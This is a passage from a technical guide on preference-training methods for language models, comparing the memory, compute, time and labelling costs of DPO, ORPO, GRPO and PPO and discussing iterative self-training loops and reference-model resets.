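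4. **Traits of the source models.** Train a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected answers by formatting alone, leaving out length, and test it on new prompts. Curci and colleagues did this for two pairs of models on school mathematics problems and reached scores of 83% and 100%, where 50% is chance. Such a classifier would not have caught the sycophancy, which had no visible form in the data. For that, run both source models through tests of the behaviors that matter in use, and be wary of any trait that the chosen model shows many times as often as the rejected one, even if it is rare in both.

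## Memory, computation and time

DPO needs more memory than SFT, and RL usually needs more than either, but the gaps in memory, computation and time differ in size. The memory and computation figures below are calculations for an 8-billion-parameter language model, and the times come from real training runs.

### Memory

Training a whole model in the usual way takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 4 for each of the two running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps. A frozen parameter needs only its 2-byte weight. A model of 8 billion parameters therefore takes 128 GB if it is being trained and 16 GB if it is frozen. The table assumes that every model in a run has the same size.

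| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Memory before activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, ORPO | Policy | None | 128 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 144 GB |
| GRPO with an automatic check and no KL term | Policy | None | 128 GB |
| GRPO with a KL term and a reward model | Policy | Reference, reward model | 160 GB |
| PPO | Policy, value network | Reference, reward model | 288 GB |

Activations are intermediate results of the forward pass that training keeps until the backward pass has used them. Their memory use grows with the number of tokens in a batch, the number of layers and the width of the model. In both DPO and ORPO, a preference pair contains two answers, each with its own copy of the prompt, so 64 pairs produce about twice the activations of 64 SFT examples. The reference model in DPO adds little activation memory because it has no backward pass. Gradient checkpointing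 saves memory by discarding most activations and recomputing them during the backward pass, which adds roughly one forward pass of computation.

These extras can exceed the totals in the table. *Rethinking Local Learning* (2026) reports a peak of 62.6 GB on each of eight GPUs during GRPO updates of Llama-3.1-8B, or about 500 GB altogether. Qwen2.5-7B, a slightly smaller model, needed 75.4 GB per GPU. The parameter count gives only a minimum, so a short trial with the longest answers in the dataset is a better guide to memory use.

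RL also needs memory for generating text. To avoid reprocessing the whole text for every new token, the generator stores two vectors per layer for each earlier token, in what is called the key–value cache. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, give its size as

2 · (S + T) · L · d

numbers per answer, for S prompt tokens, T answer tokens, L layers and width d. With 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 2 bytes per number, that is 0.52 MB per token. Llama-3.1-8B has these dimensions but shares the stored vectors among groups of attention heads, which reduces the figure to 0.13 MB. Even then, 512 answers in progress, each with 2,000 tokens including the prompt, fill 134 GB, slightly more than the policy's whole training state. Generating fewer answers at a time lowers the peak but takes longer. DPO and ORPO on an existing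 dataset need no such cache.

### Operations per pair

For a model with N parameters, a forward pass takes about 2N operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. The backward pass takes about 4N, half of it for the gradients of the activations and half for those of the weights. SFT and ORPO therefore cost 6N per token. DPO adds a forward pass through the reference model, which makes 8N. (This rule leaves out part of the attention computation, which grows with length. By the formula of Besta and colleagues, that part adds about 3% to a forward pass at 2,000 tokens and 16% at 10,000.)

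ORPO uses a quarter less computation than DPO. Hong and colleagues correctly report that it halves the number of forward passes, from four per pair to two, but they don't count the backward passes, which make up most of the work and are the same in both methods.

It saves more if one includes the SFT stage that normally comes before DPO. Suppose that both answers have n tokens, and leave out the prompt:

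- ORPO on the pair: 2n × 6N = 12nN
- DPO on the pair: 2n × 8N = 16nN
- SFT on the chosen answer: n × 6N = 6nN

One pass of SFT followed by one of DPO takes 22nN of compute, while one pass of ORPO alone takes 12nN, or 45% less. ORPO needs a separate SFT stage to match DPO, which raises its total to 18nN and reduces the saving to 18%. Extra passes can also remove the saving, since two passes of ORPO alone take 24nN.

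### Avoiding a second copy of the model

A developer can compute and save the reference log-probabilities before training, so the reference model does not have to stay in memory. For 60,000 pairs, the saved values take up about half a megabyte, and DPO then fits in the same 128 GB as SFT, not counting activations.

Precomputing saves no operations when training makes a single pass through the data, because the reference model still has to process every answer once. With three passes, it processes each answer once instead of three times, which reduces the operations per pair from 48nN to 40nN, compared with 36nN for three passes of ORPO. The saved values are valid only for one reference model and one set of pairs, so repeated training on new answers needs new values each round. They should also be computed with the same software and numerical precision as the policy's own values, or the loss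 may not start at 0.693.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) saves much more memory. It freezes the model and trains small matrices that modify it. For a weight matrix W with a rows and b columns, LoRA learns a matrix B with a rows and r columns and a matrix A with r rows and b columns, and the model uses

W + s · BA

in place of W, where s is a fixed scale. With a rank r of 16 on every linear layer inside Llama-3.1-8B, the adapters have about 42 million parameters, half a percent of the model. They need 0.7 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, and the frozen weights need 16 GB. In DPO, switching the adapters off turns the policy back into the reference model, so one copy of the weights serves for both. The total before activations falls from 144 GB to about 17 GB.

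LoRA reduces computation less than it reduces memory. The forward pass is unchanged, and gradients still have to pass back through the frozen layers. LoRA skips only the gradients of the frozen weights, which reduces the computation for an update from 6N to about 4N operations per token.

LoRA can save memory with little loss in quality. *SRPO* (2026), which introduces a self-training method for long reasoning tasks, reports that LoRA with rank 128 reached 97.8% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on AIME 2024, but this is a single test of 30 problems. The paper's figures for the memory saved are inconsistent, ranging from 66% to 73%.

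In repeated training, switching off the adapters gives the original model, not the policy from the previous round. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) solves this for two successive stages of DPO by merging the first set of adapters into the model, using the merged model as the new reference, and training a fresh set of adapters for the second stage.

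### Why RL takes so long

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, count 10N operations per generated token for GRPO: 2N to generate the token, 2N to recompute its log-probability and 6N to update the policy. Their set-up had an automatic check and no KL term. A reference model would add 2N and a reward model of the same size another 2N, for a total of 14N. PPO also needs a forward pass and an update for its value network, which add 8N and bring the total to 22N.

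GRPO also trains on more answers per prompt. With eight answers of n tokens each, the minimum of 10N per token comes to 80nN per prompt, five times the compute for a DPO pair and about 13 times that for an SFT example.

Generation accounts for only a fifth of the 10N but often takes most of the time. Besta and colleagues explain this by distinguishing work, the total number of operations, from depth, the longest chain of operations that must follow one another. In SFT and DPO, the whole answer exists before training, so the model can process all its tokens in parallel, in one forward and one backward pass. During generation, each token depends on the previous one, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 forward passes in a row. More GPUs can generate more answers at once, but they don't shorten the chain for each answer. Each pass also has to read the model's 16 GB of weights from memory,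 and adds only one token to each answer in the batch.

A system can shorten the wait by sending finished answers to the judge while it is still generating longer ones, though this requires more memory for caches and buffers. Because of this overlap, Besta and colleagues do not regard generation as the bottleneck in every system.

Generating answers remained the bottleneck in Olmo 3's RL training, even though the team ran generation and training in parallel. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, report that the GPUs reserved for training were idle about 75% of the time while they waited for new answers. Answers from the reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The final DPO runs took 1,947 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour), while the final RL runs took 115,142, including 79,537 for generation. Instability can also add time. According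 to *Olmo 3*, the final RL runs of the first 32B Think model lasted about five days, and the team lost at least one of those days to stability problems.

Morrison and colleagues found that development, meaning trial runs, failed runs and searches for good settings, took 97.1% of the GPU-hours spent on DPO and 91 to 93% of those spent on RL. The 1,947 GPU-hours of final DPO runs therefore imply about 67,000 in total. A single DPO run takes little compute, so the team could try many datasets and settings. Compute estimates for DPO should include this search.

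### Measured training times

*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (Hossain and Karmaker, 2026) gives times in hours for SFT, DPO and GRPO on the same task, estimated from observed running times. The models had to compare two texts and extract the statements that agree, conflict or appear in only one of them. All three methods used LoRA with rank 16 and three passes through the data, and GRPO sampled eight answers per prompt. The estimates are given without a model size, and the models studied ranged from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

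The last column of the table is calculated from the operation counts for full training, assuming answers of equal length. It includes a reference model for GRPO because the run had a KL term.

| Method | H100 GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours | Measured cost relative to SFT | Calculated cost relative to SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 1 | 1 |
| DPO | 1 | 32.6 | 32.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
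| GRPO | 2–4 | about 80 | 160–320 | 15–29 | 16 |

DPO took three times as long as SFT, although it needs only a third more operations per token. Most of the difference arises because DPO also processes a second answer with another copy of the prompt, which here contains two complete texts. LoRA reduces the computation for the policy's update but not for the reference pass, which raises the calculated ratio of DPO to SFT operations to 3.0. Gradient checkpointing, which both runs used, brings it back to 2.7. Padding, unequal answer lengths and evaluation during training could easily account for the remaining difference from the measured time.

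For GRPO, the estimate from counting operations is close to the low end of the measured range and about half of the high end. The estimate assumes that all operations are equally fast and that every GPU is always busy, but during generation the GPUs wait for weights to arrive from memory and for the longest answers to finish. The policy's own answers may also have been longer than the reference answers used for SFT.

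SFT used the fewest computing resources and scored highest on all four extraction tasks at every model size. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 60.0 on extracting statements that agree, compared with 55.6 for GRPO and 46.3 for DPO. The dataset included a full correct answer for every training prompt, which most developers who use preference training lack.

### The price of a round of self-training

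Repeated DPO has to pay for generation and judging as well as training. Suppose the policy writes k answers of n tokens to each prompt, a reward model of the same size scores them all, and DPO trains once on the best and the worst. The costs per prompt are:

| Step | Operations | With k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the answers | 2N × kn | 16nN |
| Scoring them | 2N × kn | 16nN |
| DPO on one pair | 8N × 2n | 16nN |
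| Total | (4k + 16)nN | 48nN |

A round with eight answers takes three times as much computation as one DPO pass over existing pairs, and three rounds take nine times as much.

GRPO with the same eight answers, the same reward model and no KL term takes 12N of compute per token, or 96nN per prompt. The DPO round takes half as much because it trains on only two of the eight answers. The two methods take equal compute when k = 2 (24nN each), when k = 8 and DPO makes four passes over the pairs (96nN each), or when repeated DPO needs twice as many prompts as GRPO to reach the same quality. DPO may compare somewhat better in hours than in compute, because it can generate a whole round of answers in one block without making training GPUs wait.

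In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the resources used in complete rounds of three methods related to repeated DPO. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 20,000 prompts per round, with answers of at most 512 tokens judged by an 8-billion-parameter reward model. XPO adds a term to the DPO loss that encourages exploration. INPO treats training as a game between policies and uses a squared loss on pairs. DENPO, their own method, also trains a second policy to find answers that the first has not yet learned to handle.

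| Method | Answers per prompt | Tokens generated (millions) | Policies trained | GPU-hours per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | 8 | 54 | 1 | 7.2 |
| XPO | 16 | 100 | 1 | 12.5 |
| DENPO | 8 | 68 | 2 | 15.9 |

INPO is closest to the calculation above. It kept the 70% of pairs with the largest difference in reward, which is about 14,000 pairs if each prompt supplied one. On that assumption, the INPO round took nearly six times as many GPU-hours per pair as Pang and colleagues' DPO run, which took 5.3 GPU-hours on about 60,000 existing pairs.

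The operation counts predict a factor of about four if the reward model scores each answer once. But INPO picked its pairs through a small tournament with ten comparisons per prompt, so it needed 20 scorings instead of eight. Including these raises the predicted factor to six. The close match is partly luck, because the two runs differed in their data and software. The way a judge compares answers clearly affects the amount of computation, though. Comparing all eight answers with one another would take 28 comparisons per prompt.

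DENPO generated as many answers per prompt as INPO but used more than twice as much compute, largely because it trained two policies. Generation therefore does not always take up most of a round's compute, and its share can vary between models. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) reports generation and updates separately for a method in which a model explores problems and then learns from its own attempts. Generation took 1.58 GPU-hours and the update 2.12 for Qwen3-8B, against 9.93 and 4.11 for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Generation made up 43% of the GPU-hours for the first model and 71% for the second, although they are similar in size. When SFT on rewritten versions of Qwen3-8B's attempts was used instead, training took 0.55 of the 3.32 GPU-hours, and generating, rewriting and checking the data took the rest.

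More rounds do not always produce a better model. Nan and colleagues continued one INPO run for three extra rounds, to a total of 45.9 GPU-hours. Its best earlier checkpoint had won 54.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, but the final one won 45.6%. DENPO reached 57.9% after three rounds, using about the same total GPU-hours.

### The cost of labels

Labels can cost far more than the computation. The GPT-4o scores for Tülu 3 cost about 3.7 cents per prompt. At that rate, labels for three rounds of 20,000 prompts would cost about $2,200. Three rounds of INPO took 21.5 GPU-hours, which would cost about $65 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour.

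Human labeling is even more expensive. If someone earning $20 an hour takes two minutes to compare two answers, each label costs 67 cents. Labeling 60,000 pairs would take 2,000 hours and cost $40,000, with only one label per pair.

Labels for a fixed dataset are paid for once and reused in every run, including trial runs. In repeated training, each round produces new answers that need new labels, and each trial with different settings needs its own labels. Both repeated DPO and GRPO need scores for all eight answers, so as a paid judge's fee rises, DPO's savings on training become a smaller share of the total cost.

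Developers can train a reward model once on a fixed set of comparisons instead of paying to have every new answer judged. Scoring each new answer then takes one forward pass, although over-optimisation remains a risk. For mathematics and code, an automatic check takes very little computation per answer, but someone first has to supply the correct results or write the tests.

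## Running several rounds of self-training

DPO and ORPO usually run once, on pairs prepared in advance. A developer can also run them in a loop, where the policy writes new answers, a judge ranks them, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs before writing the next set. This makes both methods more like RL. It also raises questions that a single run doesn't, especially which model should serve as the reference in later rounds.

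### One round, step by step

1. Take a set of prompts and sample several answers to each from the current policy, usually at temperature 1, where the model follows its own probabilities.
2. Have the judge score, rank or check the answers.
3. Form a pair from the answers to each prompt, and drop prompts where the judge found no difference.
4. Choose the reference model for this round and, for DPO, compute its log-probabilities for the new pairs.
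5. Train, usually for one pass, and save checkpoints along the way.
6. Test the checkpoints on prompts that training never uses, and keep the best one.
7. Return to step 1 with that checkpoint, or stop if it is no better than the last round's.

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, using a DPO loss that skips the interpreter's output. The researchers split 60,000 prompts into three sets, one per round, and sampled 30 answers to each prompt. Pairing a random right answer with a random wrong one gave 15,000 to 20,000 pairs per round. With 32 pairs per batch, the best checkpoint usually came after 150 to 600 updates.

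A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 77.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after SFT, and 81.5%, 82.5% and 83.9% after the three successive rounds. On the harder MATH problems, its score rose from 46.1% to 49.1%, 49.7% and 51.2%. Sampling six answers per prompt left 40% of the prompts without a usable pair in the first round and reduced the final MATH score to 49.2%. Sampling 12 answers per prompt was enough to match the result with 30.

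Rounds can be smaller than this. *AIPO* (2024) kept the total amount of data constant and varied the number of rounds. More rounds with less data in each gave higher peak performance and steadier training, but also longer answers. The final setup used 20,000 pairs per round in batches of 256, so the policy was updated only about 78 times before it generated new answers.

### What carries over from one round to the next

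Most loops continue from the weights of the previous round. Others restart from the initial model each round and train it on the newest pairs, which prevents changes, wanted or unwanted, from accumulating in the weights. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), a personality trait grew stronger under repeated DPO when each round continued from the previous round's model, but not when each round restarted from the initial model.

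Methods also differ in how they use preference pairs from earlier rounds. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* describes a loop that adds each round's pairs to all the earlier ones. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) trains only on the newest pairs, but mentions reusing old ones as a possible improvement. For a model that reasons about images, *SVSR* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2026) keeps old and new pairs in a buffer of limited size and can remove the oldest pairs as new ones arrive.

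Old data can help because a policy's answers become more alike as it improves. In the Gemma runs, the share of correct answers rose from 47% in the first round to 76% in the last. The team took 20 of the 30 answers from the current policy and 10 from the previous round's policy. When all 30 came from the current policy, the MATH score stopped improving in the third round and finished at 49.5%, compared with 51.2% for the mix.

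The judge can be a person, a reward model, an automatic check, a stronger model or the policy itself. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the model's own judgments in every round. After training, some of its models answered as if they were a person affected by the user's problem, and described their own hurt feelings. One extra round fixed this by having the model sort its answers by who seemed to be speaking, then training it to prefer those in the assistant's voice.

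A developer should avoid using the same judge to label the pairs and to choose the checkpoint. *S-SPPO* (2026) uses PairRM, a small ranking model, for both over three rounds. Scoring responses to held-out prompts with PairRM shows whether an improvement extends beyond the training prompts, but not whether a different judge would also rate the responses as better.

### Why fresh answers help

As the policy changes, a fixed set of pairs says less and less about the answers it now writes.

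Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, measured how much this matters. They trained both offline and online with IPO, a loss on pairs that aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected answers, whereas DPO always rewards a larger one. The offline runs used existing pairs. The online runs sampled both answers from the current policy and had a preference model rank them. The preference model was trained on the same pairs as the offline policy, so online training used no additional human judgments.

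The team compared online and offline training at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, with a separate "golden" preference model as the judge. In both cases, quality rose with divergence and then fell as the policy over-optimized. Online training generally gave better answers at the same divergence, and its peak was higher on all four datasets, which covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. The team searched for good offline settings but used one set of online settings throughout, which gave offline training an advantage. However, they did not equalize computation, and online training needs more of it.

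The reason online training won is less clear. Tang and colleagues tested whether the offline data covered too few kinds of answer, whether its answers were too poor, and whether the gap came from the type of loss or the size of the policy. None of these explained the gap convincingly. Offline policies were better at telling which of two answers people preferred, yet they wrote worse answers. Likelihood displacement could produce the same combination. Generating the dataset with a model close to the starting policy did reliably help offline training, and the first round of a loop does the same.

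Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, put a price on missing answers. Suppose that the ideal policy π* from the DPO derivation gives a total probability of q to the answers in the dataset. A policy that can only choose among those answers then falls short of the ideal by at least

β · log(1/q)

on the RLHF objective. With β = 0.1 and q = 0.1, the shortfall is 0.23, and further passes through the data can't reduce it. The result concerns a weighted form of SFT, but the limit comes from the data rather than the loss.

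Fresh answers do not solve the problem entirely, because the policy samples only what it already tends to write. Nan and colleagues construct a case in which INPO, a method related to repeated DPO, makes no real progress until the number of samples is on the order of exp(1/(4β)), which is about 12 for β = 0.1 and 7 × 10¹⁰ for β = 0.01. The case is artificial, but it explains why some loops deliberately sample unusual answers.

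### What resetting the reference does

After a round of DPO, the developer can keep the original reference model or replace it with the model that the round produced. If each round reaches its optimum, the effect of this choice follows directly from the formula for the best policy. The first round starts from π₀ and gives

π₁(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

where ∝ means "equal up to a factor that depends only on the prompt". If π₁ becomes the reference for the second round and the reward stays the same, the result is

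π₂(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(2r(x, y)/β)

Each further round multiplies by the same factor, so after T rounds

π_T(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(T · r(x, y)/β)

This is the optimum of a single round with β divided by T. Each round keeps the policy close to the previous one, but the later rounds don't penalize distance from π₀. With a fixed reference, every round has the same optimum, π₁.

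*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses a partial reset, in which the reference is proportional to π_t^α · π₀^(1−α), a blend of the current policy π_t and the original model π₀. The reference stays fixed when α = 0 and resets completely when α = 1. The paper studies IPO, but putting the same blend into the formula above makes the log-odds between two answers grow by less each round, and their total gain approaches the first round's gain divided by 1 − α.

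The table shows the odds in favor of the better of two answers that are equally likely under π₀, when the reward gap is 0.1 and β = 0.1.

| Reference | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (α = 0) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Half reset (α = 0.5) | 2.7 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 7.4 |
| Full reset (α = 1) | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 | 22,000 |

One could reach odds of 20 to 1 in a single round by lowering β to 0.033. The advantage of several rounds is that the later ones learn from better samples. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and β is 0.5. Each exact round multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(2), or about 7.4, so the success rate goes from 1% to 7%, 36% and 80%. The chance of finding a right answer among eight samples is 8% in the first round, 44% in the second and 97% in the third. A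 single round with a lower β would have only the first batch of samples. (In practice, a problem without a right answer produces no pair, so early progress on it has to come from what the model learns on other problems.)

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, show how good the policy must be after T exact rounds with resets. Its expected reward is within

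β · log(C)/T

of the maximum, where C is the average number of samples the starting model needs to find a best answer. For C = 20 and β = 0.1, this is 0.30 after one round and 0.10 after three. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves a related result for iterative DPO, that every exact round brings the policy closer to the optimal one.

Huang and colleagues also found that keeping the reference model fixed can be harmful. They built a problem in which the starting model finds the best answer within about six tries on average, and trained it with a basic RL method. The average reward rose steadily while the probability of the best answer fell almost to zero, after which learning nearly stopped. This can happen because a common, fairly good answer can gain probability faster than a rare, better one and displace it. A weak penalty for leaving the original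 model did not prevent this, and a strong one would also have prevented improvement. A strong penalty with regular resets of the reference avoided the problem. The work concerns RL methods, so it supports resets in DPO only by analogy.

Direct evidence comes from the Gemma model. After three rounds, it scored 83.9% on GSM8K and 51.2% on MATH with reference resets, compared with 79.9% and 48.0% with a fixed reference. The fixed-reference scores are lower than those the reset run had reached after one round, when both set-ups still had the same reference. Later rounds with the fixed reference therefore seem to have lowered the model's scores, unless the two runs differed by chance.

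In the same experiments, a middle value of β worked best when the reference reset. With a β of 0.1, the policy finished at 83.9% on GSM8K. A β of 0.01 gave the largest gain in the first round, but the policy's answers then became less varied, and it finished at 81.7%. A β of 0.5 limited the gain in each round, and the policy finished at 82.8%.

In practice, a training round does not reach the exact optimum, because the learning rate and the number of updates also determine how far the policy moves. A loop with a fixed reference can therefore improve for many rounds, even though its theoretical optimum never changes.

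By the same formula, if the judge overrates some kind of answer by a constant amount, T rounds with resets amplify that error as much as they amplify the true reward. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes how noisy labels distort one round's policy and then, through the reference, the next round's objective. Resets are therefore safer when the labels come from an automatic check than when they come from a reward model.

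If the reference is reset to the current policy at the start of a round, the loss starts at 0.693, as in the first round. With a fixed reference, later rounds generally start at a different value, which is no longer a sign of a bug. Resetting also changes how training treats old pairs. A pair that the policy learned in the first round has a positive margin against the original reference, so it has little weight in the gradient. Against the new reference, its margin is zero again, and training pushes the same preference a second time.

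### The loops of 2024

Several self-training loops from 2024 became models for later work, and they differ mainly in who judged the answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B judge its own. The model wrote four answers to each prompt and scored them on a five-point scale, and the researchers then used DPO to train it to prefer the best answer to the worst. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% after SFT to 15.4% after one round of DPO and 20.4% after two. These rates are not adjusted for answer length, which more than doubled.

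SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) needs no judge because Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) always took the chosen answer from an SFT dataset and the rejected one from the current policy. Over four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2, with more than half of the gain in the first round. Once the policy writes like the dataset, it can learn nothing more from the pairs, so SPIN cannot take a model far beyond its examples.

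*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* judged mathematical reasoning against known answers and added an SFT term to the DPO loss. Llama 2 70B Chat's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over four rounds, with the gain shrinking from 17.5 points in the first round to 0.5 in the fourth. Its accuracy on MATH rose from 12.5% to 20.8%.

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how Meta then used six rounds of post-training for a major release, Llama 3. In each round, Meta trained a reward model, sampled several answers per prompt, kept the best ones for SFT, and finished with DPO. The best models from each round generated the answers for the next. Meta used the reward model only to filter answers and did no online RL.

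According to Lambert and Timbers, by 2026 recipes had moved on to large-scale RL and to training many specialist models whose skills a single student model then learns. Some of these recipes still use repeated rounds. Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, learns from more than ten specialists in two rounds, with updated specialists in the second.

### From offline DPO to online DPO and GRPO

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how often a policy needs to generate new answers, which none of these loops shows. It varied s, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the answers. Training is fully online at s = 1, while at s = 100 the answers come from weights up to 100 updates old. Offline DPO never refreshes the generating model. All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and GRPO served as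 the RL comparison.

The mathematics problems came from NuminaMath, a large public collection, and their answers were checked automatically. DPO used one right and one wrong answer per problem, both chosen at random. The table gives accuracy in percent. AMC23 is a small set of competition problems.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
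| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO achieved about half of the possible gain, and the other methods differed little in achieving the rest. The standard errors on Math500 are between 1.1 and 1.6 points, so the last four rows cannot be ranked reliably. These errors measure variation across repeated samples from each trained model, and results might vary more across repeated training runs. GRPO used eight answers per problem. With four answers instead, it reached 55.7% on Math500, and with twelve it reached 57.6%.

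With s = 100 and 64 pairs per batch, the policy trained on up to 6,400 pairs between refreshes and still did as well as with fresh answers at every update. A round of 20,000 pairs in batches of 256 has about 78 updates, fewer than the 100 between refreshes here, so an ordinary loop may already get most of the benefit of online training if it runs for enough rounds.

For instruction following, the team used 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. They scored the answers with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and paired the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Two versions of GPT-4 judged the results. All figures are percentages, and those for AlpacaEval 2 are adjusted for length.

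| Training | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-1106 | ArenaHard, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | ArenaHard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

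The gap between offline and online training is much larger here. Part of it may come from the small number of prompts, because 1,500 updates at 32 pairs per batch go through the 1,000 prompts 48 times. Online DPO trains on new answers each time, whereas offline DPO reuses the same ones. A larger offline dataset might have narrowed the gap. Online DPO scored above GRPO in three of the four columns, and GRPO led in the fourth.

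Refreshing less often was also riskier on this task, and training became too unstable to use at s = 100 (about three passes through the prompts).

Gains on one task transferred little or not at all to the other. Online DPO on conversations reduced accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%, while online DPO on mathematics raised the AlpacaEval 2 score, with GPT-4o as the judge, only from 32.0% to 36.2%. Training on both at once gave 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval 2. Training on conversations first and then mathematics gave 54.7% on Math500 and 71.9% on AlpacaEval 2, but the reverse order left Math500 at 33.3%.

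The team updated the reference model along with the policy in the semi-online and online mathematics runs and kept it fixed in the chat runs. With a fixed reference in mathematics, the answers of online DPO could shrink until they were too short to solve the problems, and accuracy on held-out problems fell. Early in training, the model's short answers were right more often than its long ones, so the preference pairs tended to favor short answers. This explains why the answers became shorter, but not why updating the reference prevented it. In the chat runs, answers grew longer because the reward model favored length, so the team adjusted the reward for length when selecting checkpoints.

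All the semi-online and online mathematics runs, including GRPO, lost entropy, meaning that the model became more certain of each next token and its samples varied less. Answer length stayed stable, so tracking length alone would not have revealed the loss. Adding an entropy reward to the DPO loss did not keep entropy steady at any of the strengths the team tried. The chat runs lost less entropy, perhaps because a reward model gives graded scores, while the mathematics check only marks answers right or wrong. Offline DPO has no comparable measurement because the team measured entropy on the training answers, which did not come from the current policy.

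Training on every pairing of a right and a wrong answer did no better than training on one random pair, and combining the DPO and GRPO losses did not help either. DPO sometimes diverged suddenly. Raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimizer that limits the size of steps when gradients are tiny, made this less common.

### ORPO over several rounds

There seem to be no published experiments that compare ORPO with DPO over several rounds. The argument below is therefore based on the ORPO loss and supported by results for DPO with an SFT term.

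When ORPO is run in a loop, the chosen answers are the policy's own best samples, so the SFT term trains the model to produce such answers more often. Suppose the judge picks the best of eight answers and SFT reproduces the distribution of these winners exactly. One answer from the new policy is then as good, on average, as the best of eight from the old one. After three rounds, it is as good as the best of 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 answers from the starting model. The KL divergence from the starting model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n for the best of n, which gives bounds of 1.2 after one round and 5.2 after three. DPO with a fixed reference would counteract this divergence, but the ORPO loss does not measure it.

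The SFT term also has a slight bias towards short answers. If the judge chose at random, SFT on the full log-probability of the policy's own samples would change nothing on average, because each answer already turns up as often as the policy predicts. ORPO divides the log-probability by the number of tokens m, and for samples from the policy

E[(1/m) · ∇ log π(y | x)] = ∇ E[1/m]

Training thus raises the average of 1/m, which makes answers shorter. Lanchantin and colleagues suspected a similar bias when they added a length-normalized SFT term to DPO. A judge that favors long answers would counteract the bias toward short ones.

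The strength of ORPO's preference term changes between rounds. Its gradient contains the factor 1/(1 − P), where P is the average probability per token, and P rises as the policy becomes more certain. For a pair in which both answers have the same P, with λ = 0.1, the weights on raising the chosen answer and lowering the rejected one are 1.25 and 0.25 at P = 0.8, and 2 and 1 at P = 0.95. A λ that makes training mostly imitation in the first round may therefore strongly lower the probability of the model's own rejected answers in the third, so it would be sensible to retune λ between rounds.

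Experiments with DPO loops suggest that an SFT term helps mainly when the model is new to the task. In the Gemma experiments, adding the term lowered the final scores from 83.9% to 81.7% on GSM8K and from 51.2% to 49.5% on MATH, and the best model came from the second round instead of the third. When the team started from a model with only 100 steps of SFT, the same term raised the first round's GSM8K score from 57.8% to 61.0%. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no benefit from an SFT term on a finished chat model, where the probability of the chosen answers was not falling much. The success of *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* fits this pattern, because its starting model had no prior SFT on the math problems.

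SFT alone, on the model's own correct answers, raised the Gemma model to only 79.2% on GSM8K and 47.3% on MATH. If ORPO's small λ means that most of the training effect comes from its SFT term, repeated rounds of ORPO might do little better than SFT alone. The low variety of ORPO's answers would also limit its gains.

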